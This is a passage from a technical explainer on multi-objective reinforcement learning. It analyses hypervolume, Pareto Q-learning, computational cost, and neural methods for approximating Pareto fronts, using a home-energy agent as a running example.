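The last term is the same for every policy, and in this example $V_1V_2$ is always 4. The ranking therefore depends only on $tV_1 + sV_2$, a weighted sum whose weights come from the reference point. Lowering the reference point on sustainability increases the weight on comfort, which is why C wins when the reference point is (0, −1). When the reference point is very low on both objectives, the weighted sum outweighs $V_1V_2$ for any policies, and hypervolume has the same difficulty as weighted sums in selecting a policy like B.

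Hypervolume does not require a designer to enter weights, but choosing a reference point can have much the same effect. In bargaining, the reference point may be what each side would get without an agreement. The home-energy agent has no such baseline, so someone must decide how much comfort counts as no gain. If the objectives were moral values, such as fairness and safety, that decision would be a moral judgement.

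Multiplying the gains also makes improvements look very large when there are many objectives. In a traffic-light task with sixteen objectives, Park and Sung report that their method achieved about 38 times the hypervolume of the method it was based on. A single policy's hypervolume would grow that much if every gain increased by about a quarter, because 1.255^16 is about 38. This is only a rough guide, since their hypervolumes are for sets of policies, but it shows that a 38-fold increase in hypervolume need not mean anything close to a 38-fold improvement on any objective.

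### Changing the units

Changing an objective's units does not affect how hypervolume ranks the options. If the household multiplies every comfort score and the reference point's comfort value by ten, every region becomes ten times as wide, so all the hypervolumes increase tenfold and their ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to the comfort scores and the reference point's comfort value makes no difference either. Nash required his solution to have this property, because a person's utility has no natural unit or zero. The ranking from a weighted sum can change with the units. With equal weights, A and C originally tie at 2.5, but multiplying comfort by ten gives A a score of 7 and C a score of 20.5.

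An easy mistake is to convert the scores but not the reference point. A and C tie when measured from the reference point (−1, −1). If the comfort scores increase tenfold but the reference point stays the same, A scores 55 and C scores 82.

Non-linear changes are a more serious problem, because they can alter the ranking even when the designer converts the reference point correctly. Suppose the household squares its comfort scores and keeps the reference point at (0, 0). A, B and C, which previously tied at 4, now score 4, 8 and 16. With square roots instead, they score 4, 2.8 and 2, so A wins. Neither change affects which policies are more comfortable than others, so the Pareto set stays the same. To use hypervolume, the household must therefore put the comfort levels in order and also decide whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. That is difficult for comfort,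 and for a value like fairness there may be no agreed way to do it.

### HB-MORL

Evolutionary algorithms were already using hypervolume to guide their search when Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, HB-MORL, is a modified form of Q-learning. For each state and action, it stores a single Q-vector, which contains an estimated return for each objective. It also keeps a list of Q-vectors that is empty at the start of each episode. Each step goes as follows:

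1. For every available action, the agent calculates the hypervolume of the list with that action's Q-vector added.
2. It takes the action that gives the largest hypervolume, or occasionally a random one. In the experiments, the chance of a random action was 0.1.
3. It adds the chosen action's Q-vector to the list.
4. It applies the same rule to find the best action in the next state, and moves the current Q-vector towards the reward plus the discounted Q-vector of that action.

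Suppose the list contains only (1, 4) and the reference point is (0, 0). An action worth (1, 4) would add nothing to the hypervolume, one worth (2, 2) would add 2, and one worth (4, 1) would add 3. The agent would take the third action, which adds the most because it scores high on the first objective, where the list is weak.

It is not clear why this should lead to good policies. The list contains estimates from successive steps of one episode. If the home-energy agent estimates (1, 4) in the afternoon and (4, 1) in the evening, these are both estimates of what is still to come that day, not two policies the household could choose between. A list can therefore cover a large area without corresponding to a good policy or a varied set of policies.

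The convergence proof for Q-learning does not carry over directly to HB-MORL, although Van Moffaert and colleagues argue that HB-MORL can rely on it because it keeps the same update rule. The proof assumes that the agent updates towards the largest Q-value in the next state. HB-MORL's choice also depends on the list, and therefore on how the agent reached that state, which the table of Q-vectors does not record.

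Each run of HB-MORL produces one policy, so Van Moffaert and colleagues obtained a set by running it several times from random initial Q-values. They recommend HB-MORL for users who cannot easily state their preferences in advance.

### Three ways to choose actions in Pareto Q-learning

In Pareto Q-learning, each action already has a set of vectors that represent different ways of continuing, so hypervolume has a clearer meaning. The algorithm still needs a way to decide which action to explore. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three rules:

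- The hypervolume rule prefers the action whose set has the largest hypervolume.
- The cardinality rule pools the vectors of all the actions, removes the dominated ones and prefers the action with the most vectors left.
- The Pareto rule chooses at random among the actions that have at least one vector left after the same pooling.

In the afternoon, the home-energy agent chooses between waiting, which has the set {(1, 5), (2, 3), (4, 2)}, and preheating, which has the set {(3, 3)}. With (0, 0) as the reference point, waiting has a hypervolume of 12 and preheating has 9, so the hypervolume rule prefers waiting. When the two sets are pooled, preheating's vector dominates (2, 3), which leaves two vectors for waiting and one for preheating, so the cardinality rule also prefers waiting. The Pareto rule treats the two actions equally.

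No household has yet said that it prefers waiting, and preheating is best for some of them. Under the hypervolume or cardinality rule, the agent would preheat only when it explored at random. If its early estimates for preheating were wrong, it would be slow to correct them, as in the Pyramid experiment.

This bias affects only which actions the agent tries. The agent stores the same kinds of sets under all three rules, so with enough random exploration, it should still find the whole front under any of them. Van Moffaert and Nowé note that some bias may be useful if the user wants only certain kinds of policy. For example, they suggest that a measure of spread could steer the agent towards policies that are far apart.

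### Conflicting results in Deep Sea Treasure

The 2013 and 2014 papers both tested HB-MORL in Deep Sea Treasure but got very different results. The game has ten treasures, worth from 1 to 124. The nearest takes one step to reach and the most valuable takes 19. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a companion to the HB-MORL paper, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé describe the Pareto front as entirely concave, which is why weighted sums find only its two extremes.

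Both comparisons measured hypervolume from the reference point (−25, 0), where the first coordinate is time, expressed as a negative number. The complete front has a hypervolume of 1,155 relative to that point.

| Method | Hypervolume, 2013 | Treasures found, 2013 | Hypervolume, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarisation | 762 | 2 | 768 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 938 or 959 | 8 | 957 |
| HB-MORL | 1,040 | 5 | Slightly below linear |
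| Pareto Q-learning with the Pareto rule | Not tested | Not tested | Whole front |

The two figures for linear scalarisation come from the same two treasures. The most valuable treasure is worth 124 and takes 19 steps, so it covers 6 × 124 = 744. The nearest covers 24 × 1 = 24, but 6 units overlap with the first rectangle, so the total is 762. The 2014 figure of 768 appears to count the overlap twice. The 2013 paper also gives two averages for Chebyshev scalarisation in different tables.

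HB-MORL had the highest score in 2013 even though it found three fewer treasures than Chebyshev scalarisation. Van Moffaert and colleagues explain that HB-MORL found good solutions more consistently, but its solutions were less spread out. The treasures also contribute very unequally to hypervolume. The five most valuable together cover 1,130, and the other five add only 25. In a separate table, HB-MORL has five treasures and a hypervolume of exactly 1,130, so it probably found the five most valuable. The lower figure of 1,040 may be an average over trials that did not always find all five.

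If these were the five treasures, the agent would have had no policy for a user who needed a treasure in fewer than nine steps. The reference point makes this omission look minor. With a reference value of −5 for treasure, which HB-MORL used while learning, the five nearest treasures would have added 65 to the hypervolume instead of 25. A user in a hurry might reasonably prefer the set with eight treasures, despite its lower score.

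The same table compares HB-MORL with Chebyshev scalarisation at eleven weights. HB-MORL scored 1,130. Chebyshev scalarisation beat that at five of the weights, with a best score of 1,145, but at the worst weight it found only the nearest treasure and scored 24. Van Moffaert and colleagues see this as an advantage of HB-MORL, because a user who sets the weights badly can get very poor results from Chebyshev scalarisation. They also tested the methods on Multi-Objective Mountain Car, in which a car must escape a valley with as little time, acceleration and reversing as possible. HB-MORL's hypervolume was about 4% higher than Chebyshev scalarisation's. HB-MORL found 37 solutions and Chebyshev scalarisation found 38.

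In the 2014 comparison, Van Moffaert and Nowé trained for 3,000 iterations instead of 500. They ran HB-MORL ten times in parallel and pooled the policies. HB-MORL's hypervolume rose at first but later declined, ending slightly below that of linear scalarisation. They attribute this to HB-MORL having nothing to direct its runs towards different parts of the front, as different weights do for a scalarised method.

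This is consistent with the hypervolumes of the individual treasures. Measured from the reference point (−25, 0), the treasure worth 124 has the largest, 744, followed by the one worth 74 with 592. If all ten runs eventually settled on the most valuable treasure, their combined hypervolume would be 744, slightly below the score for linear scalarisation. The random starting Q-values may have kept the runs different during the earlier experiment's 500 iterations, then mattered less as training continued. However, the 2013 paper mentions longer preliminary tests in which no method improved after 500 runs, and it reports no decline. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the cause remains uncertain.

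The 2014 result is the better guide to what HB-MORL does after long training. It also shows that steering learning by hypervolume does not guarantee a high final hypervolume. HB-MORL maximises the hypervolume of a list from one episode, while the experimenters measured the hypervolume of the policies from all runs combined.

Pareto Q-learning learned more slowly than the scalarised methods at first but overtook them under all three rules. The Pareto rule performed worst at first and best by the end, which Van Moffaert and Nowé again attribute to its treating incomparable actions equally. The rules hardly differed in Pressurized Bountiful Sea Treasure, so the choice between them probably matters less than storing whole sets of vectors.

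### Tree search and recent uses

Monte-Carlo tree search plans by simulating many sequences of actions and recording the results in a tree. At each branch, it usually favours the action with the highest upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to the average reward. With several objectives, the estimates are vectors, so the search needs a way to compare them.

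*Multi-objective Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Wang and Sebag, 2012) uses hypervolume to choose which actions to explore. The algorithm keeps an archive of the non-dominated results found so far. For each action at a branch, it calculates the hypervolume of the archive plus that action's vector of optimistic estimates, and it prefers the action with the largest total. Suppose the home-energy agent has already found A and C. With (0, 0) as the reference point, an action with an optimistic estimate of (2, 2) would increase the total by 1, while one with an estimate of (3, 3) would increase it by 4. The search would follow the second action, which might lead to a better compromise than any found so far.

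Unlike HB-MORL's list, the archive contains the results of complete plans, which are alternatives to each other. It also carries over from one simulation to the next, so the search gets no credit for finding the same result again. This gives the search the direction that HB-MORL's separate runs lacked.

Wang and Sebag added a second rule in *Hypervolume Indicator and Dominance Reward Based Multi-Objective Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2013), which rewards a simulation according to Pareto dominance instead of hypervolume. Dominance depends only on the order of the values on each objective, so squaring the comfort scores would not affect it, but it also doesn't show how large an improvement is. Wang and Sebag tested both rules on Deep Sea Treasure, on a three-objective task called Resource Gathering, and on grid scheduling, a hard problem of assigning jobs to a network of computers. On scheduling,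 the tree search matched the best existing methods, which did not use reinforcement learning, but it required more computation.

More recent work still uses hypervolume to choose actions. Hu, Zhao and Pan (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Pursuit-Evasion Game*, train an agent to escape a pursuer, reach a target and avoid obstacles. They score each action by multiplying its three Q-values, which gives its hypervolume measured from the reference point (0, 0, 0). In their example, an action worth (6, 9, 8) scores 432, the highest of the six actions. An action worth (1, 1, 14) scores only 14, although it is by far the best on the third objective.

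In this case, the choice of reference point could cause errors. The rewards are changes in distance, so they are negative when the agent moves closer to the pursuer or an obstacle. If two Q-values are negative, their product is positive. An action with Q-values (−2, −3, 4) would therefore score 24 and beat one with (2, 3, 3), which would score 18. By the proper definition of hypervolume, the first action would score zero, because it is below the reference point on two objectives. The product is safe only if every Q-value is above the reference point, or if the algorithm sets negative gains to zero.

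Other researchers use hypervolume as the reward itself. *In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) trains a policy to choose which design to test next when there are several objectives. After each test, the reward is the proportion of the maximum possible hypervolume that the results so far cover. The reference point is the worst value on each objective. Dividing by the maximum keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the same policy can learn from tasks with very different scales. Researchers also use hypervolume contributions when training language models, as in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025).

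## What computing a Pareto set costs

Deep Sea Treasure has only ten Pareto-optimal value vectors, but a task with far fewer states can have a thousand. The amount of work depends only partly on the size of the front. An agent also has to combine intermediate sets of vectors and gather enough experience to estimate them, and hypervolume takes time to compute.

### How large the front can get

Suppose the home-energy agent makes ten choices in a row, each in favour of either comfort or sustainability. The first choice adds 1 to the chosen objective, the second adds 2, the third adds 4, and so on, without discounting. The ten choices add 1,023 in total, and the agent can split this between the objectives in any whole-number proportion. With $n$ choices, the possible value vectors are

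$$(k,\ 2^n - 1 - k) \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, 2^n - 1$$

More comfort always means less sustainability, so none of these vectors dominates another. The front has 1,024 vectors after ten choices, over a million after twenty and over a billion after thirty.

However long the chain is, a convex coverage set needs only two policies, one that always chooses comfort and one that always chooses sustainability. Under any weighted sum, each unit moved from comfort to sustainability changes the score by the same amount, so at least one of these two policies is optimal.

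The front doesn't always grow this fast. If every choice added 1 instead, ten choices would produce only 11 different vectors, because many policies would have the same totals. The doubling rewards are a worst case, but they show that a problem with few states can still have a large front.

### Combining and pruning sets

Random transitions increase the computation because Pareto Q-learning evaluates an action by trying every way of choosing one vector from each possible next state. With $b$ next states and $k$ vectors per state, there are $k^b$ combinations, so three next states with ten vectors each give 1,000 combinations.

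How many combinations survive pruning depends on the vectors and the probabilities of the states. Suppose each of the three states has the vectors (0, 9), (1, 8) and so on up to (9, 0). If the states are equally likely, the 1,000 combinations produce only 28 different averages. If the probabilities are 1/111, 10/111 and 100/111, all 1,000 averages differ and none dominates another. An earlier action that led to three states with 1,000 vectors each would have a billion combinations.

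Pruning also takes time. Comparing every pair among 1,000 vectors requires 499,500 dominance checks, each covering up to $m$ objectives. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, cite a faster method that takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ vectors with two or three objectives. Each further objective adds another factor of $\log n$.

Pruning removes fewer vectors as the number of objectives grows. Among 1,000 vectors with random values that are independent across objectives, an average of about 7 are undominated with two objectives, 29 with three, 76 with four and 765 with ten. With ten objectives, one random vector has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all of them. Real objectives are rarely independent, and the front has fewer vectors when objectives tend to rise together and more when they conflict.

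### Computing hypervolume exactly

Hypervolume takes little computation with two objectives. The method is to sort the policies by comfort and add up vertical strips, as in the earlier calculation for A, B and C. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the general version, called a dimension sweep, which sorts the vectors by their last objective, cuts the dominated region into slices at those values, and multiplies the size of each slice's base by its thickness. Finding the size of each base is a hypervolume problem with one fewer objective. Each added objective typically multiplies the running time by up to $n$, although specialised algorithms for three objectives still take only $n \log n$ time.

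*Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) gives a best known bound of roughly $n^{m/2}$ for the more general problem of measuring any union of boxes. In 2013, Timothy Chan published a faster algorithm for hypervolume that runs in about $n^{m/3}$ time for four or more objectives, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Objectives | Growth of exact computing time | Effect of doubling the number of vectors |
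|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | $n \log n$ | Slightly more than twice the time |
| 4 | $n^{4/3}$ | About 2.5 times |
| 6 | $n^2$ | About 4 times |
| 9 | $n^3$ | About 8 times |
| 16 | $n^{16/3}$ | About 40 times |

Bringmann and Friedrich proved that computing hypervolume is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, so the 2013 HB-MORL paper is correct to call computing hypervolume NP-hard, but the term understates the difficulty.

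Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of value vectors. Each variable becomes an objective, and each clause becomes a vector with a 1 for every variable in the clause and a 2 for every other variable. For example, the formula "$x$ and $y$" has two clauses, $x$ and $y$, which become the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1). Their hypervolume from (0, 0) is 3, and three of the four ways of assigning true or false to $x$ and $y$ make the formula false. The hypervolume equals this count for every formula of this type. A fast method for computing hypervolume with any number of objectives would therefore also count these assignments quickly, which computer scientists think is impossible. The result does not rule out fast methods when the number of objectives is small and fixed.

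### Estimating hypervolume

Simple random sampling estimates hypervolume poorly when there are many objectives. A policy that scores 0.5 on each of sixteen objectives that run from 0 to 1 dominates only 1/65,536 of the space, so about three of 200,000 random points would land in the region it dominates.

Bringmann and Friedrich avoid this problem by sampling only inside the dominated region. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

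1. It picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to the volume of the policy's box.
2. It picks a random point in that box.
3. It draws policies at random, all equally likely, until it finds one whose box contains the point.

The more the boxes overlap, the fewer draws the third step takes on average. For A, B and C, the box areas add up to 12, and the third step takes an average of two draws. Multiplying 2 by the average box area, 12/3, gives the correct hypervolume of 8.

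The running time is proportional to $nm/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted relative error. The estimate is within that error with a probability of at least 3/4, which can be raised by repeating the procedure. By the paper's formula, 1,000 vectors require about 1.8 million draws for an error of 10% and 168 million for 1%. The number of draws does not depend on the number of objectives, although each draw takes longer when there are more values to compare.

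Estimating one policy's contribution to the hypervolume is harder than estimating the total. An estimate within 1% of a total of 1,000,000 can be off by as much as 10,000, far more than a contribution of 5. *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008) proves that most of the contribution questions that matter to evolutionary algorithms are hard even to approximate. These results concern the worst case, and typical sets can be much easier. The paper's method handled cases with at least ten objectives and 100 vectors, which no earlier exact algorithm could solve.

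### How much experience the agent needs

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to pay for its data. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gives upper bounds for learning randomised policies under the Chebyshev rule. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error in the Chebyshev score. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, learning a policy for one set of weights takes at most

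$$\frac{m H^4 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Alternatively, the agent can explore once without knowing the weights, favouring the actions about which it is most uncertain. This takes up to

$$\frac{H^6 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, after which the agent can compute a policy for any weights without further exploration. By these formulas, exploring once becomes cheaper when there are more than $H^2/m$ sets of weights to cover, or 50 for ten-step episodes with two objectives. This is only a rough guide, because the formulas are upper bounds and omit constants. In both cases, halving the error requires four times as many episodes.

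After a single exploration phase, the agent still has to calculate a policy for each set of weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible sets for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and about 3.3 million for sixteen.

### Keeping fewer policies

One remedy is to ignore small differences. Roijers and colleagues describe an approximate Pareto front in which every possible policy $\pi'$ has a stand-in $\pi$ that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective:

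$$V_i^{\pi} + \varepsilon \ge V_i^{\pi'} \quad \text{for every objective } i$$

In the ten-choice chain, a tolerance of 51, about 5% of the range, reduces the front from 1,024 policies to ten. The reduction shrinks as objectives are added. With a tolerance of 5% of each objective's range, the approximate front needs at most 20 policies for two objectives and at most 8,000 for four. If the algorithm discards vectors at every step, the tolerance at each step must be smaller because the errors can accumulate.

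The tolerance can remove a policy that someone wants. With a tolerance of 1, A can stand in for B, since it has more sustainability and only 1 unit less comfort. The approximate front could then consist of A and C, leaving out B, the compromise. Someone also has to decide which differences are negligible. One unit may be negligible for comfort but matter a great deal if the objective counts serious injuries.

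A convex coverage set saves more, particularly when transitions are random. In the example with three next states and ten vectors each, it needs at most 28 of the 1,000 combinations if there are two objectives. For any weights, the best combination consists of the best vector from each state. As the weight on comfort rises from 0 to 1, the best vector in each state changes at most nine times, so the combination changes at most 27 times. But, as before, the set omits policies like B.

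Roijers and colleagues also mention Lorenz optimality, which assumes that if the total stays the same, a smaller gap between two objectives is better. In the ten-choice chain, this leaves only (511, 512) and (512, 511). This reduction depends on a judgement about fairness, and it makes sense only if the objectives have comparable units.

A designer can also limit the number of policies and choose those with the largest combined hypervolume. Guerreiro and colleagues report that finding the best subset is NP-hard with three or more objectives. A simpler method repeatedly adds the policy that increases the hypervolume most, and it always achieves at least 63% of the best possible hypervolume. If the home-energy agent may keep only two policies, the best pair is A and C, which has a hypervolume of 7 but leaves out the compromise, B. Each policy has the same hypervolume on its own, so the simpler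 method might start with B and end with a pair whose hypervolume is 6.

### Searching from corner to corner

If randomised policies are allowed, an algorithm can find the exact front without trying every policy, because each corner of the polytope of achievable value vectors is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, proved that policies at neighbouring corners differ in their action in just one state, except in cases that would have zero probability if the rewards and transition probabilities were drawn at random.

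The ten-choice chain is an exception, because its two corners differ in all ten choices. If the exchange rate between comfort and sustainability varied slightly from choice to choice, the best policy would switch one choice at a time as the weight on comfort increased. There would then be eleven corners, each differing from the next in one choice. Hand-built tasks often repeat the same rewards, so exceptions may be more common among them than the theorem implies.

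The search works as follows:

1. It solves the problem for one arbitrary set of positive weights, which gives a first corner.
2. It evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state and discards the dominated ones.
3. It works out which edges and faces around the corner belong to the Pareto front, and adds the corners at their other ends to a queue.
4. It takes the next corner from the queue and repeats the last two steps until the queue is empty.

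With eight states and seven actions, each corner has 48 policies to check, out of about 5.8 million deterministic policies. The third step matters because, with three or more objectives, a list of corners does not determine the front. An edge between two corners may belong to the front even though none of the faces around it does.

Li and colleagues compared their method with optimistic linear support, which repeatedly solves the problem for the weights where a new policy could improve the set most. Optimistic linear support solves a complete single-objective problem for each corner, while their method solves only one in total. In their tests, with five or eight states and four objectives, the running time of optimistic linear support rose much more steeply with the number of states and actions than that of their method. However, their method evaluates $S(A-1)$ policies at each corner, which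 would be 90,000 per corner with 10,000 states and ten actions, so it might not keep its speed advantage on large problems. It also requires a complete model of the environment, and it computes the front for randomised policies, so B would not be among the corners.

### Suspending vectors and merging objectives

Pruning during learning can reduce the training needed, but it may require more memory. Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz compared MPQ-learning with MPQ2, the version that suspends dominated vectors, on parts of Deep Sea Treasure with one to six columns. In the smallest version, MPQ2 needed fewer training steps and had a lower peak number of stored vectors (96 instead of 134). In the largest, it still learned faster but stored about four times as many vectors as MPQ-learning. MPQ2 stored over 30,000 vectors in that version, which has only six treasures, so finding a front can take far more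 memory than storing the final result.

Park and Sung instead reduce the number of objectives by replacing the original rewards with a smaller number of weighted averages. As the agent learns, a neural network reconstructs the original rewards from these averages, and the method adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction more accurate. The method then applies an existing algorithm for learning with weighted sums to the averages.

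Every original reward has a positive weight in every average, so a policy that dominates another on the original objectives also scores higher on every average. A policy that is best for a weighted sum of the averages must therefore be Pareto-optimal for the original objectives. However, the method can miss many Pareto-optimal policies. It can miss policies like B, and because it searches only some of the possible weighted sums, it can also miss policies in the original convex coverage set.

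In the traffic-light test, each of the sixteen objectives measures waiting time in one incoming lane, and the method reduced them to four averages. This produced the 38-fold increase in hypervolume mentioned earlier, from $4.4 \times 10^{61}$ to $166.9 \times 10^{61}$. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data that allows negative weights, gave a hypervolume of zero, as did Park and Sung's method when they removed the requirement for positive weights. In the spacecraft-landing test, reducing five objectives to three increased the hypervolume about eightfold. Each figure averages the six runs left after Park and Sung dropped the best and worst of eight.

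Merging makes sense for traffic lanes, where waiting times tend to rise and fall together. It is riskier for objectives that matter for different reasons. A reward that is almost always zero, such as a penalty for a rare serious accident, may add little to the average reconstruction error, so the method could give it very little weight. Two values that move together during training may also stop doing so later, when the agent can no longer trade one against the other.

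### What is practical in 2026

The clearest successes in computing exact Pareto fronts of deterministic policies are on grids of about a hundred cells, with two or three objectives and about ten solutions. Tasks with more states can still be manageable if their fronts are small, while a chain of thirty choices can be infeasible. Computing the exact hypervolume is rarely the obstacle at this scale, and a designer can estimate it when there are ten or more objectives.

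Larger tasks require neural networks, which usually give only an approximate front. Park and Sung say that most benchmarks for these methods have two to four objectives, although they cite a jet-engine controller with eight and military decisions with dozens. Their sixteen-objective result shows that problems with more objectives are feasible if the objectives are related closely enough to merge. A designer who wanted a separate objective for each of a dozen moral values would have far more objectives than most of these benchmarks, and would probably have to merge some values or settle for part of the front.

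## Approximating the set with neural networks

A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the outputs are useful. A deep Q-network takes a state, such as a camera image, and estimates the Q-value of every action, even in states the agent has never visited. Pareto-DQN, from 2019, extended deep Q-networks to several objectives.

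One difficulty is that a network has a fixed number of outputs, while a set of non-dominated vectors can grow or shrink. Many later methods avoid this by taking the desired trade-off as an extra input and producing one policy at a time. The form of that input largely determines whether they can find a compromise like B.

### Weights as an input

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced Envelope Q-learning, which trains a single network to handle every possible weighting of the objectives. The network takes the state and a set of weights, and outputs a vector of Q-values for each action. With three actions and two objectives, it outputs six numbers. The agent takes the action whose vector has the highest weighted sum.

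During training, the agent stores each step it takes and reuses it with many different weights. For each stored step, the algorithm draws random weights $\mathbf{w}$ and calculates a target for the network:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}')$$

The search covers both the actions in the next state $s'$ and the network's predictions under other weights $\mathbf{w}'$. Suppose a household puts a weight of 0.8 on comfort and 0.2 on sustainability, and the network predicts only (1, 4) for the evening under these weights, a weighted sum of 1.6. Under the opposite weights, the network predicts (4, 1), because the agent happened to find policy C while training with them. An ordinary update for the household would use (1, 4), but the envelope update uses (4,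 1), which has a weighted sum of 3.4 under the household's own weights.

The network first learns to match the target vectors, which keeps its predictions close to returns the agent can get. Training then shifts gradually towards matching their weighted sums. Yang and colleagues proved that the exact version of the update converges to the best weighted sum for every set of weights. They report that their method performed about twice as well as one without the envelope search in a Super Mario game with random weights.

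Envelope Q-learning cannot learn B, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that it can. Their stated target is the convex coverage set.

### Networks that generate policies

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one policy network has trouble serving all weights at once. Their method, PSL-MORL, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network whose outputs are the parameters of another network. Training repeats these steps:

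1. The algorithm draws random weights and gives them to the hypernetwork, which outputs a full set of policy parameters.
2. It averages these with the parameters of an ordinary policy network, in fixed proportions.
3. The agent acts using the resulting policy.
4. A standard single-objective algorithm adjusts the hypernetwork and the ordinary network to increase the weighted return.

After training, a user can enter any weights and get a policy without further learning. The method's performance depends heavily on the averaging step. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the hypervolume was 8.63 million with averaging and 1.39 million when the hypernetwork supplied all the parameters.

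A hypernetwork also saves storage. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) point out that an earlier method stored over 1,000 policy networks for one three-objective robot task. Their hypernetwork varies each policy's tens of thousands of parameters along only ten directions.

Both titles refer to the Pareto set, but both methods optimise weighted sums, so they could learn A and C for the home-energy agent but not B. Shu and colleagues defend their choice by citing a proof that weighted sums are enough if the agent may use any randomised policy. The proof doesn't cover a household that wants a deterministic policy. Even with randomisation, A, C and their mixtures tie at equal weights, so nothing directs the hypernetwork towards the even mixture.

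### A smoother rule for choosing mixtures

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* removes this tie by replacing the weighted sum with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule. The method trains two networks. A critic predicts the return on each objective from the state, an action and the weights. An actor outputs a probability for each action from the state and the weights.

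The algorithm uses the critic's predictions to decide how much each objective should count for now. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the ideal point, $\mathbf{V}$ the predicted return and $\tau$ the amount of smoothing, objective $i$ counts for

$$g_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{w_i(z_i - V_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{w_j(z_j - V_j)/\tau}}$$

and the algorithm adjusts the actor to increase the resulting weighted return. An objective counts for more when it is further from the ideal. Suppose the home-energy agent currently follows A, worth (1, 4), the ideal point is (4, 4), the weights are equal and $\tau$ is 1. Comfort then counts about 4.5 times as much as sustainability, which pushes the policy towards comfort. As comfort improves, its advantage shrinks. The full method, called CMDPI, also limits how far each new policy can move from the previous one.

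At equal weights, the rule selects the even mixture of A and C, which has return (2.5, 2.5). If the weight on comfort rises to 0.6 and there is very little smoothing, the choice moves to about (2.8, 2.2). A weighted sum would jump from A to C as the weight passed 0.5. The paper proves that each set of positive weights gives exactly one return vector, that this vector changes continuously with the weights, and that for each point on the Pareto front, some weights select it.

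The word "Pareto" is therefore accurate here, but only for randomised policies. B still cannot be reached because a mixture dominates it. The proofs also assume a finite problem with exact calculations and do not cover neural networks.

The experiments used eight tasks with discrete actions from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. Each method trained for two million steps with eight random seeds. CMDPI had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75 among six methods, compared with 3.75 for the best earlier method. The gap nearly disappeared when the methods were ranked by expected utility, which averages how well the policies serve users with different preferences. CMDPI's average rank was then 3.12 and the best earlier method's was 3.38, each with a margin of error of about half a rank. Average ranks do not show how large the differences were on any task.

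For eight robot tasks with continuous actions, the experimenters left out the limit on policy changes because it was hard to apply stably. This simpler version tied for the best average hypervolume rank among methods that do not learn a model of the environment, and it ranked first among methods that do, averaging 1.25 out of three.

### Steering a population towards gaps

PGMORL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains many separate policies instead of one adaptable network. It keeps a population of them and uses a prediction model to estimate which would benefit most from further training, and in which direction. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, argue that these predictions can be unreliable and leave the search stuck. Their replacement calculates the direction from the policies themselves. After a warm-up with evenly spread weights, each generation goes as follows:

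1. The algorithm divides the space of returns into wedges, each covering a different balance of objectives.
2. In each wedge, it ranks policies by their straight-line distance from the reference point and picks one of the best at random.
3. It finds a direction that improves every objective of that policy at once, and trains the policy in that direction.
4. It adds the new policies to an archive and removes the dominated ones.

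Hu and Luo use hypervolume only to score the results, not to make this selection. B is closer to (0, 0) than A or C, but it would be compared only with policies in its own wedge.

The third step uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect an objective. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for comfort and (0, 2) for sustainability. The algorithm finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which here is (0.8, 0.4), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A small step in this direction improves both objectives by the same amount.

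Hu and Luo say this avoids building in a prior preference, but "the same amount" depends on the units. If the designer multiplies the comfort rewards by ten, the algorithm still equalises the two gains, so comfort improves by only a tenth as much as sustainability in the original units. Moral values have no natural common unit, so someone would have to choose the scale.

After a third of the training, the algorithm devotes half of its effort to filling gaps. It finds the policies furthest from their nearest neighbours and trains each policy and its neighbour in opposite directions. It also pushes the best policy on each objective further out. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, leaving out this stage reduced the hypervolume from 5.74 million to 5.32 million and made the sparsity about 13 times worse.

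PA2D-MORL might find B, but it is not guaranteed to. Its training follows weighted gradients, which tend to lead away from concave regions. However, the archive keeps every non-dominated policy, so it would keep B if training happened to produce it. Fine-tuning near a gap makes finding B somewhat more likely.

### Comparing scores on the same robots

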